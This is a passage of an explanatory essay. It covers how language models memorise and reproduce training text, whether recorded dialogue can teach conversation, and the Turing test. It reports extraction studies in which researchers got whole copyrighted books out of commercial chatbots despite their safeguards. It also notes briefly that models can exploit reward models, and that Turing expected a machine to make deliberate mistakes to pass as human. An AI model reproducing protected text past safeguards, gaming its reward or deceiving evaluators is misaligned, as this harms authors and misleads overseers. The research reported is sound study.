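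For *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave one of Meta's early Llama models 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby* and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. The probability was about 35%, which requires the model to give each correct token an average probability of roughly 98%.

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish memorisation, extraction and regurgitation. A model has memorised a piece of training text if somebody can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Extraction means deliberately getting such a copy from the model. Regurgitation means the model outputs a near-exact copy, whatever the user intended. A model can therefore have memorised a book without ever reproducing it in conversation, and a study that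 extracts the book is little evidence of how often users get pieces of it unasked.

### Size, repetition and the length of the prompt

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues identified about 600 passages that GPT-2 had memorised from 40 gigabytes of web text. They found these by hand, so the number was only a minimum. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) made the search systematic with an exact definition. It splits a passage from the training text into an opening *p* of *k* tokens and the string *s* that directly follows. If the model is given *p*, always picks the most probable next token and outputs exactly *s*, then *s* counts as extractable with *k* tokens of context.

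Suppose the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model receives "My phone number is" and continues with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

The researchers applied this test to passages from the training text, always checking whether the model reproduced the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training text by this measure.

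To find out what makes a passage extractable, they also drew a sample in which heavily repeated passages were far more common than in the training text. The percentages are therefore much too high for typical text, but the trends are clear. A model ten times larger reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models also reproduced more when given longer prompts. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training text, and the share reproduced rose steadily as repetitions grew into the hundreds.

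A better model might complete more passages because it guesses better, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different set of web pages. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. GPT-2 mostly completed number sequences, repeated symbols and common phrases, which a model can guess without having seen the original page.

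### Whole books

Copying varies hugely between texts, which averages of this kind don't show. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

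For three of the models, the table shows how much of each of two novels lay in passages the model would reproduce at least 1% of the time, or at least half the time. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was one of the authors suing Meta over its use of their books.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 50% or more |
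|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both novels. Most of the 200 books gave results like those for *Sandman Slim*, and a random passage from Books3 had only about a 0.6% chance of being extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. But the same model had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Given the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book, it generated a near-perfect copy of all 304 pages, which scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is an exact match.

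To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. They could extract only copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only a few short stretches of one book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These included a passage from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech, both quoted by Coates and widely available on the web.

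Repetition probably explains much of the gap between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, since fans have quoted *Harry Potter* on many websites. But it can't explain all of the variation, because Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* in pieces, while models of about the same size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce 4% and 6%. Their training data may have included less of the book, or their developers may have trained them differently.

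Commercial chatbots have safeguards that are supposed to stop them from reproducing their training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. Counting only long, nearly exact passages, their most successful runs recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the entire text of four books, two of them in copyright.

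All these tests probably miss some copying, because a text with one word changed is no longer an exact match. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted copies with small deviations. For the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 and a sample of Wikipedia text, this raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. That is a large relative increase, but the method still failed to extract over 97% of the passages.

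### How much text would fit

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store at all, to investigate whether it could have memorised most of its training text in a form nobody has managed to extract.

Researchers trained small networks on random strings of tokens. Such strings contain no grammar or facts, so a network can get better at predicting them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. If somebody who has the trained network needs only 104 more bits to write down the string, the network must hold the other 600. The researchers added up these savings over all the strings. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however many strings they used.

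Morris and colleagues mention the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. English takes a few bits per token even when well compressed. If we assume 3, the model could store about 10 billion tokens if it used its parameters for nothing else, less than a thousandth of what it trained on.

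By the same arithmetic, a model can easily hold a few whole books. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has very roughly 100,000 tokens, or 300,000 bits at the same rate. A model with 70 billion parameters has room for about 250 billion bits, so the book would take up around a millionth of that space.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter doesn't necessarily apply to every model. Morris and colleagues got it from networks with at most 20 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models in use, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in a test with random labels. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. Even at 30 bits per parameter, nearly as many as computers normally use to store one, the 8-billion-parameter model could store only about half of one per cent of its training text.

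Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real web text, after removing all duplicates. Networks trained on little text stored individual passages. Once there was more text than they could hold, they stored less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a network with no room left has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalisation, the correct handling of cases not in the training text.

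With enough training text, the networks completed passages from it no more often than passages that were new to them, so they could have predicted whatever they still reproduced even if they had not been trained on it. This fits well with the results on books. Models generally memorise little of a passage that occurs once in trillions of tokens, but they memorise *Harry Potter* because its text occurs repeatedly.

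### When nobody is trying

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied how models copy text when users aren't trying to extract it. They gave models several thousand ordinary requests, such as a travel blog post about Rwanda or a satire about bad coffee, and searched the responses for every stretch of at least 50 characters that also appeared word for word in 10 terabytes of web text.

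Between 7% and 15% of the models' output matched text on the web in strings of at least 50 characters, with Gemini models at the bottom of the range and Claude 3 Opus at the top. Matches this short can be common phrases that nobody would call plagiarism, such as "One of the most important things to keep in mind is", which has 51 characters. Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

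The amount of overlap depended heavily on the kind of request. Explanatory writing overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Some overlap is expected, since there are only so many ways to give a person's date and place of birth. When the models answered story prompts from Reddit, half of their stories had no 50-character match.

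People copy less than models do by this measure. Aerni and colleagues collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training ended, and at least half the texts of each kind had no match of 50 characters. In the models' output, such matches made up as much as 7.5% of the typical text. But the human average for film reviews was over 7%, because a few reviewers had copied other people's reviews wholesale, which the models rarely did.

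A model's output can match text on the web because the model memorized that text or because both use stock phrases. In a test that helps separate these causes, the researchers asked for news articles about real events, some from before the end of a model's training and some from after. The articles about later events couldn't be copies of the coverage, yet they still matched the web about half as much as the others. So perhaps half of the overlap in articles about known events was the ordinary language of news reports, and the rest depended on what the model had seen.

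These models were from 2024 and the web text ended in March 2022, so the true overlap with their training text was probably higher. A much smaller figure comes from the lawsuit *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026) reports that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates, and that the longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

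The experts in the lawsuit were apparently looking only for the suing publishers' articles, whereas Aerni and colleagues counted a match with any page on the web, so their respective figures of 24 in 20 million and 7% to 15% do not necessarily conflict. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet is unlikely to get a paragraph of *The New York Times*, however much the model has memorised. The conversations are also in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs.

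Both sets of figures concern text that the model produces from its parameters. Many chatbots can now also search the web. The software puts the pages it finds into the context window, and the model can copy from them. Rijo points out that the result looks the same to the user either way. The mechanism is closer to that of a retrieval chatbot, except that the model can shorten or rewrite the text.

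A retrieval chatbot such as Jabberwacky would score 100% on Aerni and colleagues' measure if its longer replies were compared with its own log. The language models scored far lower, at 15% or less. It is harder to say whether the rest of their output was new in any interesting sense.

### New wording and new thoughts

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, proposed the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording is new. They first choose a minimum length, say five words. A word counts as new if it isn't part of any stretch of five or more words that appears on the web. Suppose a twelve-word sentence contains only one such stretch, and it is five words long. Then seven of the twelve words, or 58%, are new. With a minimum of six words, all twelve are new. The index adds up these percentages over a range of minimum lengths, so a text scores highly if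 even its short phrases are unusual.

The researchers compared models with published novelists, popular modern poets and famous speakers, after removing copies and quotations of those people's works from the web text. The people scored 66.2% higher on average. The gap was largest for speeches (115%) and smallest for poems (31%). Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no clear difference.

Training on human judgements lowered the models' index by an average of 30.1%. Lu and colleagues suggest that this training pushes models towards a style that people tend to like. If so, some of what looks like copying occurs because a model uses a narrow range of phrases, which it can do without having memorised any particular page.

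Their comparison is rather hard on the models. It set older ones, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, against writers like Hemingway, whom few people could match. But Aerni and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they compared models with ordinary Reddit users, so the gap doesn't depend entirely on the choice of writers.

A text can score high without containing a new idea. A new English translation of a well-known fable may have hardly any five-word sequences that appear on the web, although the story is 2,500 years old. Lu and colleagues found some sign of this in the models. When they also counted close paraphrases as matches, the human lead in novel writing grew from 52% to 103%, because the models' new wording was more often a slight variation on something already online.

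Nonsense, such as GPT-2's whales and their "umidauda" or words drawn at random from a dictionary, would score even better on the Creativity Index. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked people to rate 200 short stories, half by people and half by recent language models. A story's Creativity Index had almost no correlation (0.07) with how creative the raters found it. They gave the models' stories an average of 3.27 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human stories came from a Reddit forum, so this doesn't contradict the lead that Lu and colleagues found for professionals.

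### Tracing a reply to its source

Another approach is to look for the sources of a single reply. Most companies keep their training text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text behind its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the longer and more unusual stretches of an OLMo reply that appear word for word in the training text. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

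Reading through that much text for each reply would take too long, so the researchers sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find a stretch of the reply, the program goes straight to where it would fall in that order and checks how much of it matches the text at the neighbouring positions.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that contained the words "I'm going on an adventure", which the tool found in fan fiction about hobbits. In another, the model correctly solved a problem from a difficult American mathematics competition. One step, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the training text.

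Neither match shows where the words came from. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the output. The model may have learned to write "I'm going on an adventure" from a thousand other documents, and anyone who works out the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 will get 210. Even if the model remembered that line, it still had to determine that the problem required it.

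The tool can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 paper on tracing computer code, tested it on programs whose variables had been renamed, which doesn't change what a program does. Each new name interrupts the match, and for anything longer than about 15 tokens, the tool was much worse than a rival method at finding the true source. It would miss a copied essay for the same reason if a student had replaced every tenth word.

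Detecting some copied text in a language model's output doesn't show that the rest is copied too. Many people know a few poems by heart, but we don't conclude that everything they say is recited. The storage estimates also count against that conclusion for a language model, because it has room for at most a small fraction of its training text.

In a sense, the model does stitch its output together from fragments much shorter than 50 characters, but this is equally true of people, who seldom invent words and mostly use familiar phrases. Outputs differ in how well the fragments fit the question and each other. Jabberwacky used whole sentences that people had written, and it still told Liz that it was a banker and then that it didn't know what a banker does.

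## Is there a reason in principle why recorded text cannot teach conversation?

Newer chatbots copy less than older ones and lose track of the conversation less often, so neither fault looks like a fixed limit on machines. But Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, think there is such a limit. Landgrebe and Smith argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), two years before Smith presented *Neural Chitchat*, that no computer program can ever master human conversation. They expanded the argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), and kept its core in the second edition (2025).

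### No model, no program

The argument has three premises. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in conversation. A program needs such a model to converse as people do, because a computer can only carry out what mathematics can express. Artificial general intelligence, meaning machine intelligence as broad as a person's, would require the ability to converse. If all three are true, no program can converse as people do, and so no program can have general intelligence.

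Landgrebe and Smith set a high standard for conversation. The machine must keep up a spoken dialogue of any length, see the other person and sometimes take the initiative. The person must be able to pursue their own goals in the conversation without making a special effort for the machine. Landgrebe and Smith accept that programs can handle narrow exchanges, such as booking a haircut.

The first of their three grounds for the claim about models is mathematical. Scientists model processes that unfold over time with differential equations, which need a small number of variables with regular relationships, or with models of random processes. Many models of random processes have the Markov property, which means that the next step depends only on the present one. Conversations don't have this property. In their example, Mary says something in round 7 that Jack can only understand by thinking back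 to round 3. It reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, and he answers with that, which makes sense to him but baffles her. They class neural networks as models of random processes, so they expect these networks to fail in the same way.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that no corpus could cover the variety of human conversation. A trained program works on new cases only if they resemble its examples, and people can talk about anything they have experienced, read about or imagined. Interviews are too stylised, they say, and recordings of people talking to Siri or Alexa are useless because one of the speakers is a machine.

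Finally, nobody records how listeners interpret what they hear. Landgrebe and Smith mention that the linguist Jef Verschueren tried to spell out everything implicit in the question "Go anywhere today?" and still hadn't covered it all after 15 lines. A corpus contains the question and somebody's answer, but not the implicit meaning that connects them.

### Does conversation defeat the mathematics?

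The objection about the Markov property is the easiest to answer. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its turns, each given all the turns before it, just as the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. This holds for any random process. It doesn't require that a turn depend only on the one before, or that turns follow a bell curve. A language model estimates these probabilities, so when it replies to round 7 it can also use round 3, provided both are in its context window. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the usual models of share prices make much stronger assumptions, but a language model doesn't need them. The objection about variety still stands, because this rule doesn't show whether a program can learn these probabilities from a finite corpus.

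They also call turns like Jack's "erratic" and compare them to an atom splitting in radioactive decay, an event unrelated to anything that came before. The comparison is odd, because Jack's answer depends on Mary's remark and on his own memory. Shortly afterwards, they cite radioactive decay as a process that equations describe well. Physicists can predict very accurately how many atoms in a large sample will split in a given time, though not when a particular atom will.

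Nobody, including Mary, could have predicted Jack's answer either, but she can still talk to him. A machine in her place would need to respond sensibly to his story once he had told it. A machine in Jack's place would need to answer Mary sensibly, but not necessarily as the real Jack would have.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon draws a related distinction in his review of the book for Philosophie.ch. Meteorologists may never be able to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, the brain's complexity might rule out an exact copy of one person without ruling out a machine with human-level intelligence.

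Simon also doubts that good approximations are unavailable in principle, citing NASA's recent successes with its DART and OSIRIS-REx missions. Spaceflight is a rather favourable example, because Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, lists the solar system, along with phones and cars, among the systems that are not complex in his sense. Simon's better argument is that people themselves use flawed approximations to deal with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock markets. Either such approximations are enough for a machine to cope too, or they aren't enough for people.

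The missing interpretations are a more serious difficulty, but a corpus contains some evidence of them. If one person asks "Can you reach the salt?" and the other says "Here you go", the reply shows that the second person took the question as a request. Landgrebe and Smith accept that interpretations show up indirectly in this way, and conclude only that what was implicit can't be *fully* recovered from what was said. But people can't fully recover it either, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves point out that a misunderstanding can go unnoticed for an entire conversation.

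In one of their examples, a salmon catches a smelt "because it was quick", and then an otter catches "it" because it was slow. They argue that a machine would need to know how these animals hunt to work out what each "it" refers to. That is probably true, but people have written a great deal about what otters eat, so a program could learn such facts from text.

Other information never gets into text. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts the impossibility argument and singles out Landgrebe and Smith's example of pauses. How long a silence can last before it means something depends on whether the speakers are at a cocktail party or a memorial dinner, and on whether one of them is looking at a phone. A typed transcript usually leaves this out. This limits what a machine can learn from text, but developers can also train it on sound and video.

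### Impossible, or just very hard?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that the book conflates two claims. The weaker claim is that we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems such as the brain, and the stronger is that there can be no such method. The book asserts the stronger claim, but Rapaport finds that its evidence supports only the weaker one. For instance, it says that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model".

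Mathematicians can prove that some things are impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The standard proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result to explain what they mean by impossibility, but, as Rapaport points out, they offer no comparable proof for conversation. They say that the new mathematics needed would be a bigger discovery than the calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled out such a discovery. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined the calculus either.

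He also argues that a machine doesn't need a perfect model. The book warns that a machine with an inadequate model might miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes do the same. This argument is slightly unfair to Landgrebe and Smith because, as Simon explains their terms, a model only has to be accurate enough for the task. They have since replied that their argument does not involve perfection, and that mathematics cannot model even a parrot finding food in a situation new to it.

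But if the standard is "accurate enough for the task", we can't tell whether a program meets it by mathematics alone, and someone has to test the program by talking to it.

The link between conversation and general intelligence is also open to dispute. Landgrebe and Smith reject a rival definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, because a worm one millimetre long that reproduces in a compost heap would qualify. But the worm can do very little else, so nobody would call its intelligence general. People also often converse without much thought. Two neighbours who discuss the weather know roughly what each will say and how the exchange will end, so a machine that can do the same has not shown much intelligence. Conversation is therefore a weaker sign of intelligence than the book's argument requires, since the book, according to Rapaport, calls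 mastery of language sufficient for general intelligence as well as necessary. A generally intelligent machine may still need to be able to converse.

### Imitating and taking part

The computer scientist Philip Cohen made a different objection to chatbots trained on recorded dialogues. He wrote in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018) that this training lets a machine imitate a dialogue but not participate in one. In his account, a participant has intentions, and someone with an intention acts on it and is committed to achieving it. If an attempt fails, they try again as long as they believe they can succeed. The neural chatbots of the time did not try to achieve anything with what they said.

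Suppose somebody asks where the film *Dunkirk* is playing, and the showing has sold out. A program that imitates dialogues might correctly name the cinema. A cooperative listener would infer that the person probably wants to see the film there and needs a ticket. The listener would then say that the showing has sold out, mention another cinema that has seats tomorrow, and offer to buy tickets.

Cohen objected to learning conversation purely by predicting what people say next, but he didn't conclude that machines can't reason in these steps. He had built a prototype that did, using a planner that treated questions and requests as actions, like buying a ticket.

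Today's language models meet Cohen's standard better than the chatbots he criticised. When a coding agent runs a program, gets an error message and tries another approach, it does roughly what he asked for, though the goal still usually comes from the user. But in the test with Jay's snowballs, models answered before they had all the facts, which a cooperative listener would not do.

### What Landgrebe and Smith expected in 2019

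An argument that something is impossible should yield predictions, and Landgrebe and Smith made several in their 2019 paper. They predicted that most people "will rapidly sense" that a machine is not a normal speaker, because it has no intentions and can't react properly as a conversation develops. They also wrote that XiaoIce's flaws would prevent "any sane user" from forming a long-term relationship with it.

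For typed conversation, this has turned out to be wrong. Judges in some short tests have mistaken language models for people, although Rapaport (2026) reports in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people still disagree about whether any model has passed Turing's test. Many users have also formed lasting attachments to chatbots. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that typed tests don't meet their full standard, which requires a spoken conversation in which the machine can see the other person. But XiaoIce's users were mostly typing too, and Landgrebe and Smith expected them to notice immediately.

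They also predicted that no amount of data would be enough, even "orders of magnitude" more than Google had used to train its translation program. Part of their evidence was that GPT-2 correctly answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions, such as which American state has the largest land area. A year later, GPT-3, a much larger model of the same kind, correctly answered 14.6% of questions from the same collection, and 29.9% when it was given some examples first.

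Developers have since used enormous amounts of text. The 15 trillion tokens in Morris and colleagues' example are roughly 11 trillion words. Somebody who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3 billion words in 70 years, so reading all of that text would take more than 3,500 lifetimes. The text still covers only a tiny fraction of all possible conversations.

Rapaport notes that the book called it impossible even to begin collecting the data for a network that could respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. He adds that ChatGPT arguably does respond in this way, though he doesn't think it understands what it says. "Any conversation" is still too strong, because models do worse when users reveal a request piece by piece. But models now handle a huge range of subjects that nobody prepared them for individually, which the argument from variety gave no reason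 to expect.

### A score for conversation

The most specific prediction was about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It works well for the board game Go because a computer can count the points. Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody could use it to produce convincing conversation, because conversation has "no winning" that a machine could score automatically and consistently.

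Landgrebe and Smith knew of attempts to invent a score. XiaoIce's developers used the number of turns in a session, and another team rewarded replies for following from the previous turn and for avoiding dullness and repetition. Landgrebe and Smith called the second team's results "appalling". They also considered having a program learn the score from observed behaviour, but rejected this because too few patterns in conversation occur often enough.

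Developers solved the problem by training chatbots on human comparisons between replies. Suppose a user asks, "Do you know how to get red wine out of a carpet?" One reply is "Yes, I do," and the other is "Blot it with cold water before it dries." Almost everybody prefers the second, and developers can use that preference without defining what winning a conversation means or deciding how many points the advice deserves.

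The network that learns to predict these choices, called the reward model, gives each reply a score *r*. A common formula for the probability that a person will prefer reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the advice about cold water scores 2 and "Yes, I do" scores 0.5, the predicted probability that a person will choose the advice is 82%. If the person chooses it, training slightly widens the gap between the scores. After many thousands of comparisons on different subjects, the reward model can also score replies that no person has judged, which provides the automatic score that Landgrebe and Smith thought developers couldn't have.

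Since the reward model makes mistakes, a chatbot trained to earn high scores from it could learn to exploit them. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original language model:

$$r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{reply})}{\pi_0(\text{reply})}$$

Here π₀ is the probability that the original model gave the reply, π is the probability that the current model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5. A gushing reply scores 3 but has become 100 times more likely, so its total is 3 − 0.5 × ln 100 ≈ 0.7. A plain reply scores 2 and has become twice as likely, so its total is 2 − 0.5 × ln 2 ≈ 1.65. Training therefore favours the plain reply.

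Training on human judgements was already an established method when Landgrebe and Smith made their prediction. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that, like conversation, has no ready-made score. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

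Human comparisons also partly supply the missing interpretations. Somebody who prefers the advice about cold water has understood that the question was a request for help, and their choice records this. So Landgrebe and Smith were partly right about recorded dialogue, because developers did need something that ordinary text doesn't contain, but they could get it by asking people to compare replies.

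They were also partly right about consistency. The people who compared replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The score also measures only which reply people like, and this is probably one reason models answer too early and agree too much.

### "Nothing has changed"

The first edition of the book came out shortly before ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT*, Smith (2023) granted that the new chatbot seemed to be general AI, since it could respond to prompts on every subject. He still classed it as narrow AI because it works only from a fixed body of data, much as the world of a video game contains only what the software specifies. He found that it did well on J. K. Rowling but invented philosophers with the surname of his colleague J. K. Nyíri, about whom there is far less on the internet.

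Smith blames such inventions partly on the program's tendency to avoid phrases like "I don't know". Four years earlier, he and Landgrebe had complained that chatbots said "I don't know" far too often. Both complaints were fair at the time, but a fault that developers can reverse in four years probably doesn't come from a mathematical limit.

In 2024 Smith wrote that "nothing has changed in our arguments" since ChatGPT appeared. He repeated that every conversation between people is a complex system, for which nobody can collect representative data. Yet in the same essay he listed "language production and interpretation" among the few intellectual tasks that narrow AI has already shown it can do. This is hard to reconcile with the book, whose second edition has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. He may have meant that a program can handle sentences but not hold a conversation,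 although in 2019 he and Landgrebe had argued that machines struggle to interpret even a single sentence.

Their latest defence is Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which replies to critics who cite the universal approximation theorems. Roughly, these theorems say that a large enough neural network can come as close as you like to any continuous function. They don't guarantee that training will find the right network or that the data will be sufficient, so they prove less than enthusiasts sometimes suggest. Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising benchmark scores, because some test questions have leaked into training text and developers optimise for the tests. That is a good reason to distrust particular scores, but it doesn't explain away the experience of people who hold long conversations with these models about their own work, which no benchmark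 contains.

An anonymous reader's review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), called its premises "strong but leaky" and suggested looking at how language models were actually doing. If Landgrebe and Smith's argument is compatible with whatever those models do, it no longer predicts how well a machine can converse.

### If conversation means shared intentions

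They could give up the predictions and still say that a chatbot doesn't really converse. On this view, a conversation is something people do together, in which each wants something and tries to understand what the other wants. A machine that only produces convincing replies does neither. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, hold that machines will never have a will or consciousness and can at best partly emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather.

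Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach an even stronger conclusion without using the mathematics of complex systems. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a chatbot's advice about the carpet stain would have no literal meaning, even though the advice works.

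Rapaport rejects the comparison on which such conclusions often rest. He argues that an emulation can sometimes be the real thing, especially when it emulates information processing. A simulated storm doesn't make anybody wet, but a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. The dispute is then about whether simulating an intention, like simulating addition, produces the real thing.

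Suppose a woman wants to practise asking her landlord to repair the boiler, and a chatbot plays the landlord. It makes excuses about the cost, though it has no money at stake. A friend playing the part would have no money at stake either, but would intend to help her and would change tactics if the practice wasn't working. By Cohen's standard, we could look for the same intention in the chatbot by checking whether it changes tactics when she is still nervous. If an intention also requires a will or conscious desire, changing tactics would not be enough to show one.

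Recorded text can teach a machine a great deal about what people want and how they try to get it. The mathematical argument doesn't show whether a machine trained on that text can want anything itself. Landgrebe and Smith allow that any entity with real intentions could evolve to converse convincingly, given enough time and pressure from its environment, even without our kind of neurons or DNA.

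## Can a conversation show that a machine understands?

People can disagree about whether a machine understands anything, even if it converses convincingly. Turing (1950) hoped to avoid that argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game.

### The imitation game

Turing first described the game with three human players. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and has to pick out the person.

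The judge can ask about anything. In one of Turing's examples, the judge requests a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines because he "never could write poetry". Asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, he pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. Later in the paper, Turing suggests that a machine would make such mistakes on purpose, since being too good at sums would give it away. He admitted that a machine might think in its own way and still fail the game. Failing therefore proves little, and Turing was interested in what passing would mean.

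Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This is a modest forecast, since guessing would give 50%, and a machine could meet it even if most interrogators identified it correctly. Some organisers have since treated the forecast as a test that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges.

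### How to win by cheating

Hugh Loebner funded an annual contest that offered $100,000 to the first program to pass a full Turing test and a smaller prize to each year's best entry. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston in November 1991, where he was a referee. The ten judges had no special knowledge of computer science. The organisers thought no program had a chance in open-ended conversation, so they limited each one to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Faulty equipment then reduced the conversations from about fifteen minutes to seven, and the number of hidden human participants from four to two.

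Five of the ten judges took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". One judge wrote "now I think I'm ready for some fun" and asked for a joke. The program turned the remark around, as ELIZA would have done, and asked why the judge needed to say so. Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. A reply that made no sense could pass as whimsy, so the judges couldn't use it to identify the program. PARRY had the same advantage. Psychiatrists failed to tell its transcripts from those of real paranoid patients, who also often give answers that don't fit the question.

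The other five programs combined fooled judges only three times in fifty chances. Three judges mistook a woman who was an expert on Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them reasoning that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

Shieber thought the prize encouraged the wrong kind of work. He imagined an annual contest for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everybody who wants to win the next contest builds bigger springs.

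In February 1996 Jason Hutchens gave himself one month to build a Loebner entry, to show that a month was enough to win. His program, HeX, won that year. He began by studying transcripts of earlier contests, as he explains in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997). He found that word-for-word repetition was the clearest sign of a machine, and that judges were more tolerant of an irrelevant reply than of "I don't know".

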